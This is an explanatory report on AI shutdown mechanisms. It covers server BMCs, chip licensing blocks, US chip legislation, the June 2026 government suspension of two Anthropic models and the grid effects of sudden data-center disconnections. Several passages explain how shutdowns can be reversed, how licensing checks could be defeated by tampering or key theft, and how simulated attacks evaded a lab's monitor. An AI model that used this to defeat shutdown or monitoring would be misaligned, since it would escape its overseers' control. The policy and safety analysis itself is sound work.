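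A BMC can usually turn a server off in two ways. It can signal the operating system to shut down, which gives programs time to save their data, or it can immediately cut power to the main board. Another command can turn the server back on, because the BMC stays powered. This helps operators recover from a false trigger, but it also lets anyone else with access to the BMC reverse a deliberate shutdown. To keep the server off, an operator also has to disconnect it at the power strip or breaker.

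One flaw can affect a whole fleet because data centers buy identical servers by the thousand and connect their BMCs to a shared management network. Servers of different brands may also use the same firmware. The American company AMI supplies its MegaRAC firmware to many manufacturers. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, lists AMD, ARM, Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro among the makers whose servers use it. Gigabyte and Supermicro both sell servers for AI work.

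In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, an authentication bypass in MegaRAC with a severity score of 10 out of 10. The flaw is in MegaRAC's implementation of Redfish, the standard interface that administrators and management programs use to control a BMC. An attacker could make a request appear to come from a trusted source, and the BMC would accept it without a password. The attacker still had to reach the interface, which is easy if the BMC is on the open internet and harder if it is on a separate management network. The server's own operating system can also reach its BMC through an internal link, so an intruder who already controls the server, or a tenant who rents the whole machine, may not need the management network.

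On June 25, 2025, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It was the first BMC flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. Eclypsium sells tools for finding such flaws, so it has an interest in making them sound alarming, but CISA lists only vulnerabilities with reliable evidence of exploitation. The listing doesn't establish that anyone used the flaw to shut down a data center, and attackers who want to spy or steal would have good reason to leave the servers running.

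Federal agencies had until July 16, 2025, three weeks after the listing, to apply the manufacturers' fixes or stop using the affected products, according to the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. This was hard for some owners because, after AMI corrects its code, each manufacturer has to build the correction into firmware for its own servers before the owner can install it. Companies were still waiting for complete patches when CISA issued its warning, according to *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns*.

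An intruder with this access could also do worse than turn servers off. Press reports linked by NIST describe a flaw that lets attackers "brick" servers, which means damaging the firmware so badly that the machine no longer starts. Cutting power to a thousand servers might set a training run back several hours, but a thousand bricked servers would have to be repaired one at a time, and any servers that still start would need a firmware check first.

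### Chips that need a license

Power strips and BMCs work only for someone who knows where the hardware is and can reach it. Offline licensing is meant to control smuggled or hidden chips by requiring new permission after a chip has done a fixed amount of work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licenses as temporary passwords that unlock a set number of operations, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the same mechanism as a "pause button" that would let governments or international bodies halt AI development on chips already in use.

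James Petrie has worked out two versions. The first, described in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), would run in firmware on existing chips. The chip must verify its firmware, block a return to older versions and have secure permanent memory. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 has all of these features, and Petrie estimated that existing chips could support licensing within a year. However, someone with physical access to the chip may be able to defeat the check by tampering with the hardware.

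The second version, by Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, puts thousands of small circuits called security blocks into every chip. Each block controls a minor but essential function, such as some of the addition or the routing of data, and decides for itself whether to perform it. The process runs as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, each block sets its usage allowance to zero.
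2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once. The chip sends the nonce to an authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authorizer, perhaps a national regulator or a group of countries, signs the nonce with a private key. The result is the license.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
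5. Each operation that the block performs reduces the allowance by one.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working.

If *A* is the remaining allowance and the block performs *r* operations per second, the chip can run for another *A*/*r* seconds without contacting anyone. To stop it, the authorizer withholds the next license and waits for the allowance to run out. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip in an unknown place that may be shielded and have no internet connection. The drawback is that shutdown is delayed. If each license lasts a week, a chip that renewed an hour ago can keep running for almost a week after the authorizer decides to stop it.

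The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old license. A random 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block renewed its license twice a day for five years, they would use about 36 trillion licenses. The chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one would then be roughly 10⁻²⁵.

The design uses many blocks to defeat physical tampering. An attacker can sometimes make a circuit skip a check with a well-timed voltage pulse or a laser, or edit its wiring with a focused beam of ions. Doing that to thousands of separate blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them would be far harder. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100-sized chip. This defense is convincing against a smuggler, but less so against a government that can influence how the chips are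 made. Petrie suggests checking for hidden changes by taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips.

The licensing service outside the chip is harder to protect. Several things could go wrong with it, and what happens next depends on whether the chips still have power:

| Event | Chips still running | Chips that have lost power |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the signing key | The thief can keep them running indefinitely | The thief can restart them |
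| Someone destroys every copy of the key | They stop for good when the allowance runs out | They never restart |
| The license server is down | They run until the allowance runs out | They can't restart until the server returns |
| Someone blocks or refuses renewal | They run until the allowance runs out | They can't restart until someone lifts the block |

A thief with the signing key could forge licenses that keep chips running after the authorizer withholds real ones, so a shutdown would fail when it was needed. The thief could not use the key to stop a chip, because the only message in the system is permission to continue. A stolen key for a smart meter with a remote off switch, by contrast, could be used to black out the customer. The public key is part of the chip's circuitry, so the authorizer can't replace it after a theft, and affected chips would accept forged licenses for the rest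 of their lives. Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches of chips, keeping the keys in tamper-resistant hardware, and requiring several independent parties to sign together. Joint signing makes theft harder, but it also lets any required party block renewal.

Destroying the key would be a more attractive attack for someone who wanted to do damage, because it would permanently disable every chip that depends on the key. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Each backup is another copy that could be stolen, so the authorizer has to balance the risk of theft against the risk of losing the key.

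If the license server fails or someone cuts the connection to it, Petrie would rely on licenses that last for days, and on satellite links or hand-carried storage devices if the outage continues. This works for running chips but not for chips that have lost power, because those restart with an allowance of zero and a new nonce. A facility that halts abruptly would therefore need the license server just when it is trying to recover, perhaps during a regional blackout that has also taken down its network.

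The number of signature requests could be a problem. A campus with 100,000 chips, each containing 10,000 blocks, would need a billion signatures at once. A service producing 20,000 a second would take about 14 hours, unless one signature could cover many blocks. Petrie doesn't discuss this problem, which seems fixable but needs to be fixed before anyone builds the system.

Two of Petrie's alternative designs are even more sensitive to power cuts. One replaces the random number with a counter that can only go up, stored in permanent memory. Each license uses one bit, and Petrie proposes 2,000 bits for five years. Daily renewals would take 1,825 of them, leaving 175 for restarts. The other design uses no cryptography. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authorizer, and each license reveals 50 of them. After 100 licenses, half of the bits have been revealed, so an attacker would have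 to guess about 25 unknown bits to forge a license, which takes around a year at one guess per second. Petrie's figure of 100 licenses assumes monthly renewal and few restarts. Someone who could cut the power repeatedly would use up the counter or expose the secret bits sooner than planned.

An intruder inside the facility could also block renewal by discarding the nonces or licenses as they pass through the owner's network. The blocks' security doesn't depend on that network, so the intruder can't forge anything, but the blocks can't force a message through. Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could stop legitimate work, and that the operator of a data center with no outside connection may not want to send out even the 10 kB or so of nonces. It also takes years to design new hardware and replace the old. Licensing may still make sense for chips at risk of theft, but for a domestic campus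 whose owner and address are public, a breaker does the same job faster and without the new dependency.

### Nvidia, China and the Chip Security Act

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to stay within US export limits. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking, as well as claims by American experts that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either capability. Nvidia denied the allegation, and on August 5 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. Reber argued that a permanent switch outside the owner's control would be a gift to hackers, but he did not object to monitoring software that customers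 choose to run.

A buyer cannot easily test such a denial. Petrie likewise writes that outsiders could trust licensed chips only after a detailed investigation of the design, the manufacturing and the handling of keys.

The Chip Security Act attracted the most suspicion of any proposal in Congress. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsored it in the Senate. Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), the original House text, presents the bill as a measure against smuggling that might also allow looser export controls for partner countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42–0 in March 2026, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

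Some critics describe the bill as a kill switch mandate, but the section behind that claim required only a study. O'Grady (2026) wrote in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article named after a 1990s encryption chip with built-in government access, that the bill "mandates a kill switch for the semiconductors themselves". The claim goes back to an earlier article by Luke O'Grady for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which cited section 4(b) of the 2025 Senate bill. That section told the Commerce and Defense Departments to examine the feasibility of "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which would include a kill switch. The earlier article treated a mandate as something policymakers might choose later.

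Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered for the annual defense bill on June 28, is more explicit. It defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include on-site audits, regular statements from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, and location checks by ping. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), had summarized the mechanisms in the committee version in much the same way, as audits, attestations or location trackers.

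A location check by ping estimates how far away a chip could be, but it can't shut the chip down. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so a reply after *t* seconds means the chip is at most 100,000 × *t* km away. A reply in 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,000 km. Delays elsewhere on the network can make a chip look farther away than it is but never closer, so it is easier to confirm that a chip is near Singapore than to prove that one is in China. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy considers such measurements often too unreliable to pinpoint a chip, which is fair, although ruling out the wrong continent takes much less precision. If a check failed, the June text would let the Commerce Department require a report, but it has no provision for disabling the chip.

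Another clause in the amendment bars reading the text as directing the Secretary of Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The clause also bars reading the text as a mandate for location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or as applying to chips in the United States. Petrie's embedded blocks are a kill switch, so the amendment does not direct the Secretary to require them.

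So the June text does not require a kill switch, and O'Grady's claim, published two months later, is wrong about it. But the clause says only what the law doesn't direct the Secretary to do, which is narrower than a ban. Other provisions include a later assessment of ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, after which the Secretary may require enhanced mechanisms. A future Secretary could argue that a broad reading of those provisions allows requiring a kill switch, though the argument probably wouldn't be strong, since Congress singled out kill switches by name.

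O'Grady's argument about cybersecurity is stronger. Manufacturers sell the same chips at home and abroad, so a flaw in tracking firmware could affect American data centers even if the law requires the firmware only on exports. Attackers can probe firmware that answers outside messages, and TLStorm is an example of what can happen when a useful connection to the manufacturer has a flaw. How serious the risk is depends on which mechanism the Commerce Department chooses, since an on-site audit, for example, adds no code to the chip.

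Industry has also questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia was more confident in private, according to Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review report, quoted him recalling the company's reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said Nvidia never put it in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's questions.

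Nvidia has since gone further on its own. It announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, and on November 30, 2026, it said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use it, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The software can track processors for US government audits. Although monitoring is not a kill switch, making it a condition of sale goes beyond the voluntary software that Reber defended in 2025.

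The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add it and two other export-control bills to the defense bill. The House's final version of the defense bill includes the act, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the text came out on December 8, that the House could vote that week, and that the chip provisions would make businesses track their chips. Neither report mentions a shutdown requirement.

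Any tracking rules would take time to arrive. Rehman (2026) found in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee version extended the original deadline for requiring security mechanisms from 180 days to a year. The June amendment kept the one-year deadline, which would fall in late 2027 if the bill passes this month. Enhanced mechanisms could come about three years after that, though the Secretary could choose not to require them.

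## False alarms, misuse by authorised holders and the dispute over backdoors

An off switch can do damage even when no outsider has broken into it. The person in charge of it may misread the situation, or the central system that sends commands may send a bad one. An employee may use it out of spite, and a government or manufacturer may use it to pressure the people who depend on the machine. Better security against outsiders helps little in these cases, because the command comes from an authorised source.

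### Genuine commands that did harm

No official is publicly known to have shut down a data center in the mistaken belief that an AI system had escaped. The closest well-documented error occurred on January 13, 2018, when an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, partly because it had never prepared one. A shutdown order could go wrong in the same way if one person can issue it under time pressure and nobody has planned how to withdraw it.

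Under OpenAI's new response procedure, Axios reported, when the monitoring system raises an alarm about an agent, staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Doubtful cases therefore end in a pause, which allows a faster response but means some stops will be mistaken. That seems sensible for a single agent, which can usually resume after a check, but it would be a poor rule for a whole campus.

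The best example of a faulty central command is the update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out on July 19, 2024. Its Falcon software runs deep inside Windows to detect intruders. The new file required 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing value, it read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking tool had approved the file. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights.

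CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines that had already crashed could not stay up long enough to download the correction. Someone had to start each of these in a recovery mode and delete the file, often after typing a 48-digit key to unlock the encrypted disk. About 99 percent of the affected software was running again by July 29. The update came from CrowdStrike through its normal channel, so checking the sender would not have stopped it. Data center owners use similar central tools to install firmware on thousands of server controllers, and a bad file sent that way could make servers impossible to restart remotely.

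In April 2007, Lonnie Denison, a contract computer administrator in a dispute with his employer, shut down part of a data center at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid. He went to the site on a Sunday night, broke the glass over an emergency power-off button and pressed it. The operator lost computer systems for hours, but there was no blackout. In September 2018, about five months after resigning from Cisco, Sudhish Ramesh remotely accessed the company's cloud account and deleted 456 virtual machines. More than 16,000 accounts on its WebEx Teams service went down, some for as long as two weeks.

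It is harder to prove that a switch was used for commercial leverage, because the manufacturer can blame a technical fault. In December 2023 three Polish security researchers reported that trains made by the company Newag contained code that stopped them from running after long stays at competitors' repair shops. Some versions compared the train's GPS position with the coordinates of the shops. Newag denies responsibility and has sued the researchers. If they are right, train operators spent months looking for a fault the manufacturer had created on purpose. A supplier with a permanent connection to a data center's power equipment could do something similar during a contract dispute.

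### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government took two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide by sending the company a letter. Anthropic had released both on June 9. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

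The US government's order to suspend access to two Anthropic models arrived on Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time allowed to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. No data center lost power, and Anthropic's other models kept running.

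In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cited an export control expert who said the department had never used this power before. Other experts doubted that the power applied, since customers use the models over the internet and export rules do not control remote access.

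The government did not publish the letter, so outsiders had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed to a power to control exports that may help develop weapons of mass destruction. In a letter dated June 18, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked the department to confirm that it had relied on a rule about military intelligence, and to give the facts behind its finding of risk.

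The two sides also disagreed about those facts. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. Sacks described the technique as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic answered in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the researchers had only got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. It tested eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

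On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that he lifted the remaining controls on June 30 and that Fable 5 was back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government expanded early access to future models.

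The order looks out of proportion to the flaw, although most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in downplaying it. CEPA, a think tank, pointed out that the government had reviewed and cleared Fable 5 before its release. The evidence for a political motive is circumstantial. The administration had already blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military use of its models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But the complaint came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks.

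Whatever the motive, the order gave the government leverage, because Anthropic's newest products stayed off until the two sides agreed on terms. Lutnick kept the right to change the license requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* raises the worry that the government can now switch off an American lab's models whenever someone reports a vulnerability.

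Lieu and Moran cite the episode in support of their AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), they complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" and promise that the bill addresses the problem. This is doubtful, because the bill's revenue threshold is based on the previous calendar year and Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Unless the Department of Homeland Security counted all versions of Claude as one system or changed the definition by rule, the model would have been exempt until at least 2027.

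In June the government also had only a report from researchers, which probably would not have counted as a covered incident. Since the bill does not change export control law, a future Secretary of Commerce could send the same letter.

### How many shutdowns would be justified

Even if everyone acts in good faith, most shutdowns could be mistakes, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a site has an emergency that justifies stopping it once in 1,000 years, and a false trigger once in 50 years. These rates are assumptions, as nobody has good data on AI emergencies. Let *r* be the yearly rate of real emergencies at a site, *f* the yearly rate of false triggers, and *d* the chance that the switch works when someone needs it. The share of shutdowns that are justified is then:

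*share* = (*r* × *d*) / (*r* × *d* + *f*)

With *r* = 0.001, *f* = 0.02 and a switch that always works (*d* = 1), the share is 0.001/0.021, or 4.8 percent, so 20 out of every 21 shutdowns would be mistakes. One site would have a shutdown only about once in 48 years, so its owner might never notice, but a country with hundreds of sites certainly would.

How the share changes as the number of sites grows depends on where the emergencies come from. The table compares two assumptions. In the first, every new site adds its own risk of an emergency. In the second, the country has one emergency per decade, at a single site, however many sites have a switch.

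| Sites with a switch | False triggers per year | Chance of at least one false trigger in a year | Justified share if each site adds its own risk | Justified share with one emergency per decade nationwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% | 4.8% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 18% | 4.8% | 33% |
| 100 | 2 | 86% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 300 | 6 | 99.8% | 4.8% | 1.6% |

Assuming that each site adds its own risk makes sense for fires and electrical faults. For a dangerous AI system, the nationwide figure is probably more accurate, because installing more switches does not create more such systems. More switches would then mean more false triggers for the same number of emergencies. Leaving sites out is also risky, since the emergency may happen at one of them.

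Requiring a second person to confirm each order could help a great deal. If it cut false triggers by 90 percent, the share of shutdowns at one site that were justified would rise from 4.8 to 33 percent. If it also caused one in ten genuine orders to fail, the share would still be 31 percent, but the country would go without a shutdown in those emergencies.

Poor detection also lowers the share. Axios reported on a test that ran Anthropic's monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and only eight were caught in all ten. The attacks were designed for the test, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary misbehavior. But if a shutdown depended on a monitor that missed half of all emergencies, the share would fall from 4.8 percent to 2.4 percent.

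A switch can be worth having even if only a small share of its triggers are real emergencies. With 20 false triggers for every real emergency, it is worth having if stopping one emergency saves more than 20 false stops cost. If a false stop costs $10 million, stopping the emergency has to save more than $200 million. Preventing a disaster that could kill thousands of people easily justifies that cost, but preventing an incident at H.R. 9917's $100 million damage threshold does not. Suspending one account costs far less than halting a campus, so it makes sense to require less certainty before doing it.

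These averages also don't show how false shutdowns are distributed over time. A faulty central command that stops all 300 sites once in 50 years produces an average of six false shutdowns per year, the same as in the table. Operators could cope with losing one site every two months, but losing all 300 in the same minute, as CrowdStrike's customers lost their computers, would be far worse.

### Is a kill switch a backdoor?

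In his August article on H.R. 9917, O'Grady calls a mandatory kill switch a backdoor, meaning a vulnerability built in deliberately. Attackers will look for it, and he expects defenders to fail to protect it more often than not. As banks, power grids and water systems come to depend on AI agents, anyone who can stop the agents can disrupt those services.

In July, Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen similarly argued in the Washington Examiner that a kill switch would not fix the problem its supporters worry about and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure (*An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*). They prefer rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. O'Grady proposes much the same alternatives, plus clear liability rules.

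O'Grady's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls and data. Along with each encrypted message, the chip sent a "Law Enforcement Access Field" containing the message's key in encrypted form. Two government agencies each held half of a second key, which was needed to decrypt the first, and investigators with legal authority could ask for both halves.

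In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories discovered a well-known flaw in this backdoor that let users block government access but gave outsiders no new way to read messages. The receiving chip checked the access field with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random fields until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average, and then send messages that investigators could not unlock. In the terms used for off switches, this was a failure on demand. O'Grady writes that researchers found a flaw that year that let unauthorized parties exploit the backdoor, but this doesn't match what Blaze found. The fear that someone might steal the stored keys was reasonable, but Blaze's result doesn't support it.

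O'Grady concedes that the analogy has limits, because Clipper threatened the confidentiality of messages while H.R. 9917 would affect the availability of AI systems. The difference is bigger than he allows. A thief with a decryption key can read messages undetected for years, whereas people notice a misused off switch at once and the operator can usually turn the service back on. But the shutdown immediately harms everyone who depends on the service.

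The best reply to the backdoor argument is that AI companies already have these switches. Any company that hosts a model needs the controls that H.R. 9917 would require, because it has to block abusive customers, fix faults and retire old versions. In June, Anthropic used its existing controls to take two models offline within hours. Some businesses pay for more control. Salesforce's MuleSoft has a product called Agent Kill Switch that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account.

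The bill also gives the government no password, key or network connection for shutting down a model, so as written it does not create a backdoor. Only the company could carry out an order. The closest thing to government access is a clause that lets the department verify compliance by several methods, including telemetry, which normally sends data out and accepts no commands.

O'Grady still has a point about concentrating control. A company's existing controls may be spread among several teams, so no single employee can stop everything. To satisfy the department, the company might combine them into one command, which would be a much better target for an intruder or an angry administrator. The bill also tells the department to publish voluntary shutdown standards. If every large company built the same mechanism from those standards, one flaw could affect them all. Both risks depend largely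 on how the department writes the rules.

The backdoor argument would be stronger for models that customers run on their own machines, because the developer would have to build remote access into the models. The bill mostly avoids this problem by covering companies that offer their systems through a hosted service or a similar interface.

Supporters also argue that going without a dependable off switch is dangerous. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, said in the sponsors' announcement that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. H.R. 9917 only partly fixes this. It requires companies to "maintain" the capability, but not to test it, and sets no time within which it must work. The department would verify a shutdown only after a company had confirmed carrying out an order, so a fault might not be discovered until the switch was needed.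 Since the bill's critics want more testing anyway, both sides could support a duty to test the switch.

### Who decides, and in which country

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches but have not made clear who would activate them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* had asked in June who could use such a switch and on what evidence. H.R. 9917 is fairly clear about who decides on a shutdown and what must be shut down.

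The bill is much vaguer about when an order is justified. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes a system acting against its operator's instructions in any "high-stakes context", which could describe an ordinary software fault in a hospital. The Secretary only has to determine that an incident has occurred, and the bill sets no standard of proof and requires no outside technical assessment. The two officials the Secretary must consult serve the same president. O'Grady's complaint that the bill leaves the government too much discretion is therefore fair.

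Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a power to block dangerous models based on third-party assessment, with protection against political favoritism. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. H.R. 9917 would improve on the June procedure by providing for a petition, court review and a report to Congress. But only the company under the order could file the petition or seek court review, so a hospital or foreign ministry that loses the service would have no appeal under the bill.

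Foreign customers have reason to worry about this. Two days after the June order, Kohli (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, wrote in India that businesses worldwide had built their workflows on a model that disappeared overnight. O'Grady predicts that H.R. 9917 would worsen these fears, particularly in Europe, where governments are already trying to depend less on American companies. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that nobody should read the order as a deliberate kill switch against Europe. That seems right, since American users lost access too. But customers abroad still have to plan for what another government can do, whatever it intended in June.

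A company can also cut off a foreign customer without an order from its own government. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara. The refiner said neither American nor Indian law required the suspension and went to court in Delhi. Microsoft restored the services within days.

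H.R. 9917 offers foreign customers little protection. The department would have to consider critical infrastructure, but the Homeland Security Act, which the bill amends, defines the term as infrastructure vital to the United States, so a power grid in Poland or a hospital in India would not count. The bill also requires notice to users, but this might come only after the service had stopped.

In Britain, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centers. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported the objection that British firms would still rely too heavily on foreign technology. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported that the government had rejected the calls for a kill switch by mid-September. Such a power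 would let ministers shut down an American model in a British data center, but it would not help a British hospital if the US government ordered the hospital's model offline. The hospital would need a second model ready to take over, preferably with its weights stored on the hospital's own servers.

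## What the sudden loss of large computing loads does to the power grid

A data center that suddenly stops drawing power disturbs everyone connected to the same grid. Power stations have to produce as much electricity as customers are using at every moment. When several large sites disconnect together, the stations briefly produce too much, and the grid's frequency and voltage rise. If either goes too high, generators disconnect to prevent damage, and the surplus can turn into a shortage. Gigawatt-scale data center loads have already disconnected several times without a shutdown order or an attack, because the data centers' own equipment reacted to a brief fault on a power line.

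### Why losing demand is dangerous

The generators in gas, coal, nuclear and hydroelectric plants turn in step, and their speed sets the grid's 60-hertz frequency. When demand falls, the turbines that drive them briefly keep receiving the same amount of steam, gas or water, and the surplus energy makes the generators spin faster.

The energy stored in the spinning machines, *E*, grows with the square of their speed. If demand falls by Δ*P* and the normal frequency is *f*₀, the frequency initially changes at this rate:

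*df/dt* = *f*₀ × Δ*P* / (2*E*)

According to ERCOT, the Texas grid needs at least 100 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy to run safely. If 1.5 GW of demand disappeared when stored energy was at that minimum, the frequency would start to rise at 0.45 hertz per second (60 × 1.5 / (2 × 100)).

At that rate, the frequency would reach 60.6 hertz in 1.3 seconds. North American standards let Texas generators disconnect after nine minutes above 60.6 hertz, and immediately at 61.8. But the formula gives only the initial rate. Within seconds, automatic controls reduce the turbines' output, and motors across the grid run slightly faster and use more power. Texas also usually has more than the minimum stored energy, which slows the rise.

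Losing a large load also raises voltage. Voltage drops along a heavily loaded line, so utilities connect capacitor banks to raise it. When the load disappears, the capacitors are still connected and push the voltage too high. The effect is strongest nearby, so it matters most where data centers cluster. ESIG, an association of grid engineers, warns that large sites disconnecting during routine faults could cause cascading outages and potentially a system-wide blackout.

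### The July 2024 event in Northern Virginia

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230 kV line and left a permanent short circuit. Breakers disconnected the line, then automatically reconnected it, as utilities normally set them to do because most short circuits clear by themselves. The breakers at the two ends made three attempts each, mostly at different times, so the line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds. Each short circuit lowered the voltage nearby to between 25 and 40 percent of normal for 42 to 66 milliseconds.

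About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centers. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's mandatory reliability standards, investigated. According to NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the data centers' own controls moved the load to backup power, and utility equipment disconnected none of it.

A battery UPS normally returns the load to the grid once the voltage recovers from a dip. Some sites also had a control that counted the dips and, typically after three within a minute, moved the site to backup power until someone switched it back by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW left the grid at that point and did not return for hours. Another type of UPS, which uses a flywheel to carry the load while a diesel engine starts, usually has to be switched back by hand as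 well.

The counting rule makes sense for a single building, since three dips in a minute suggest an unreliable supply that somebody should check. But a permanent fault on a line that recloses automatically often causes that many dips. POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, attributes the loss to two protection schemes that nobody had coordinated. Companies had also copied designs from campus to campus, so many sites reacted together.

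The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage reached 7 percent above normal, and operators disconnected capacitor banks to lower it. NERC judged that neither was dangerous, but it pointed out that grid planners had historically prepared for losing large generators rather than this much demand at once.

### A larger loss in July 2026

At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a conductor pulled loose from its fitting on another 230 kV line in Northern Virginia, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the fitting overheat. As in 2024, the line's protection worked as designed, but the data centers still disconnected from the grid. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, put the loss at about 3,800 MW, the largest that PJM had experienced. PJM runs the grid for 67 million people between Washington and Chicago.

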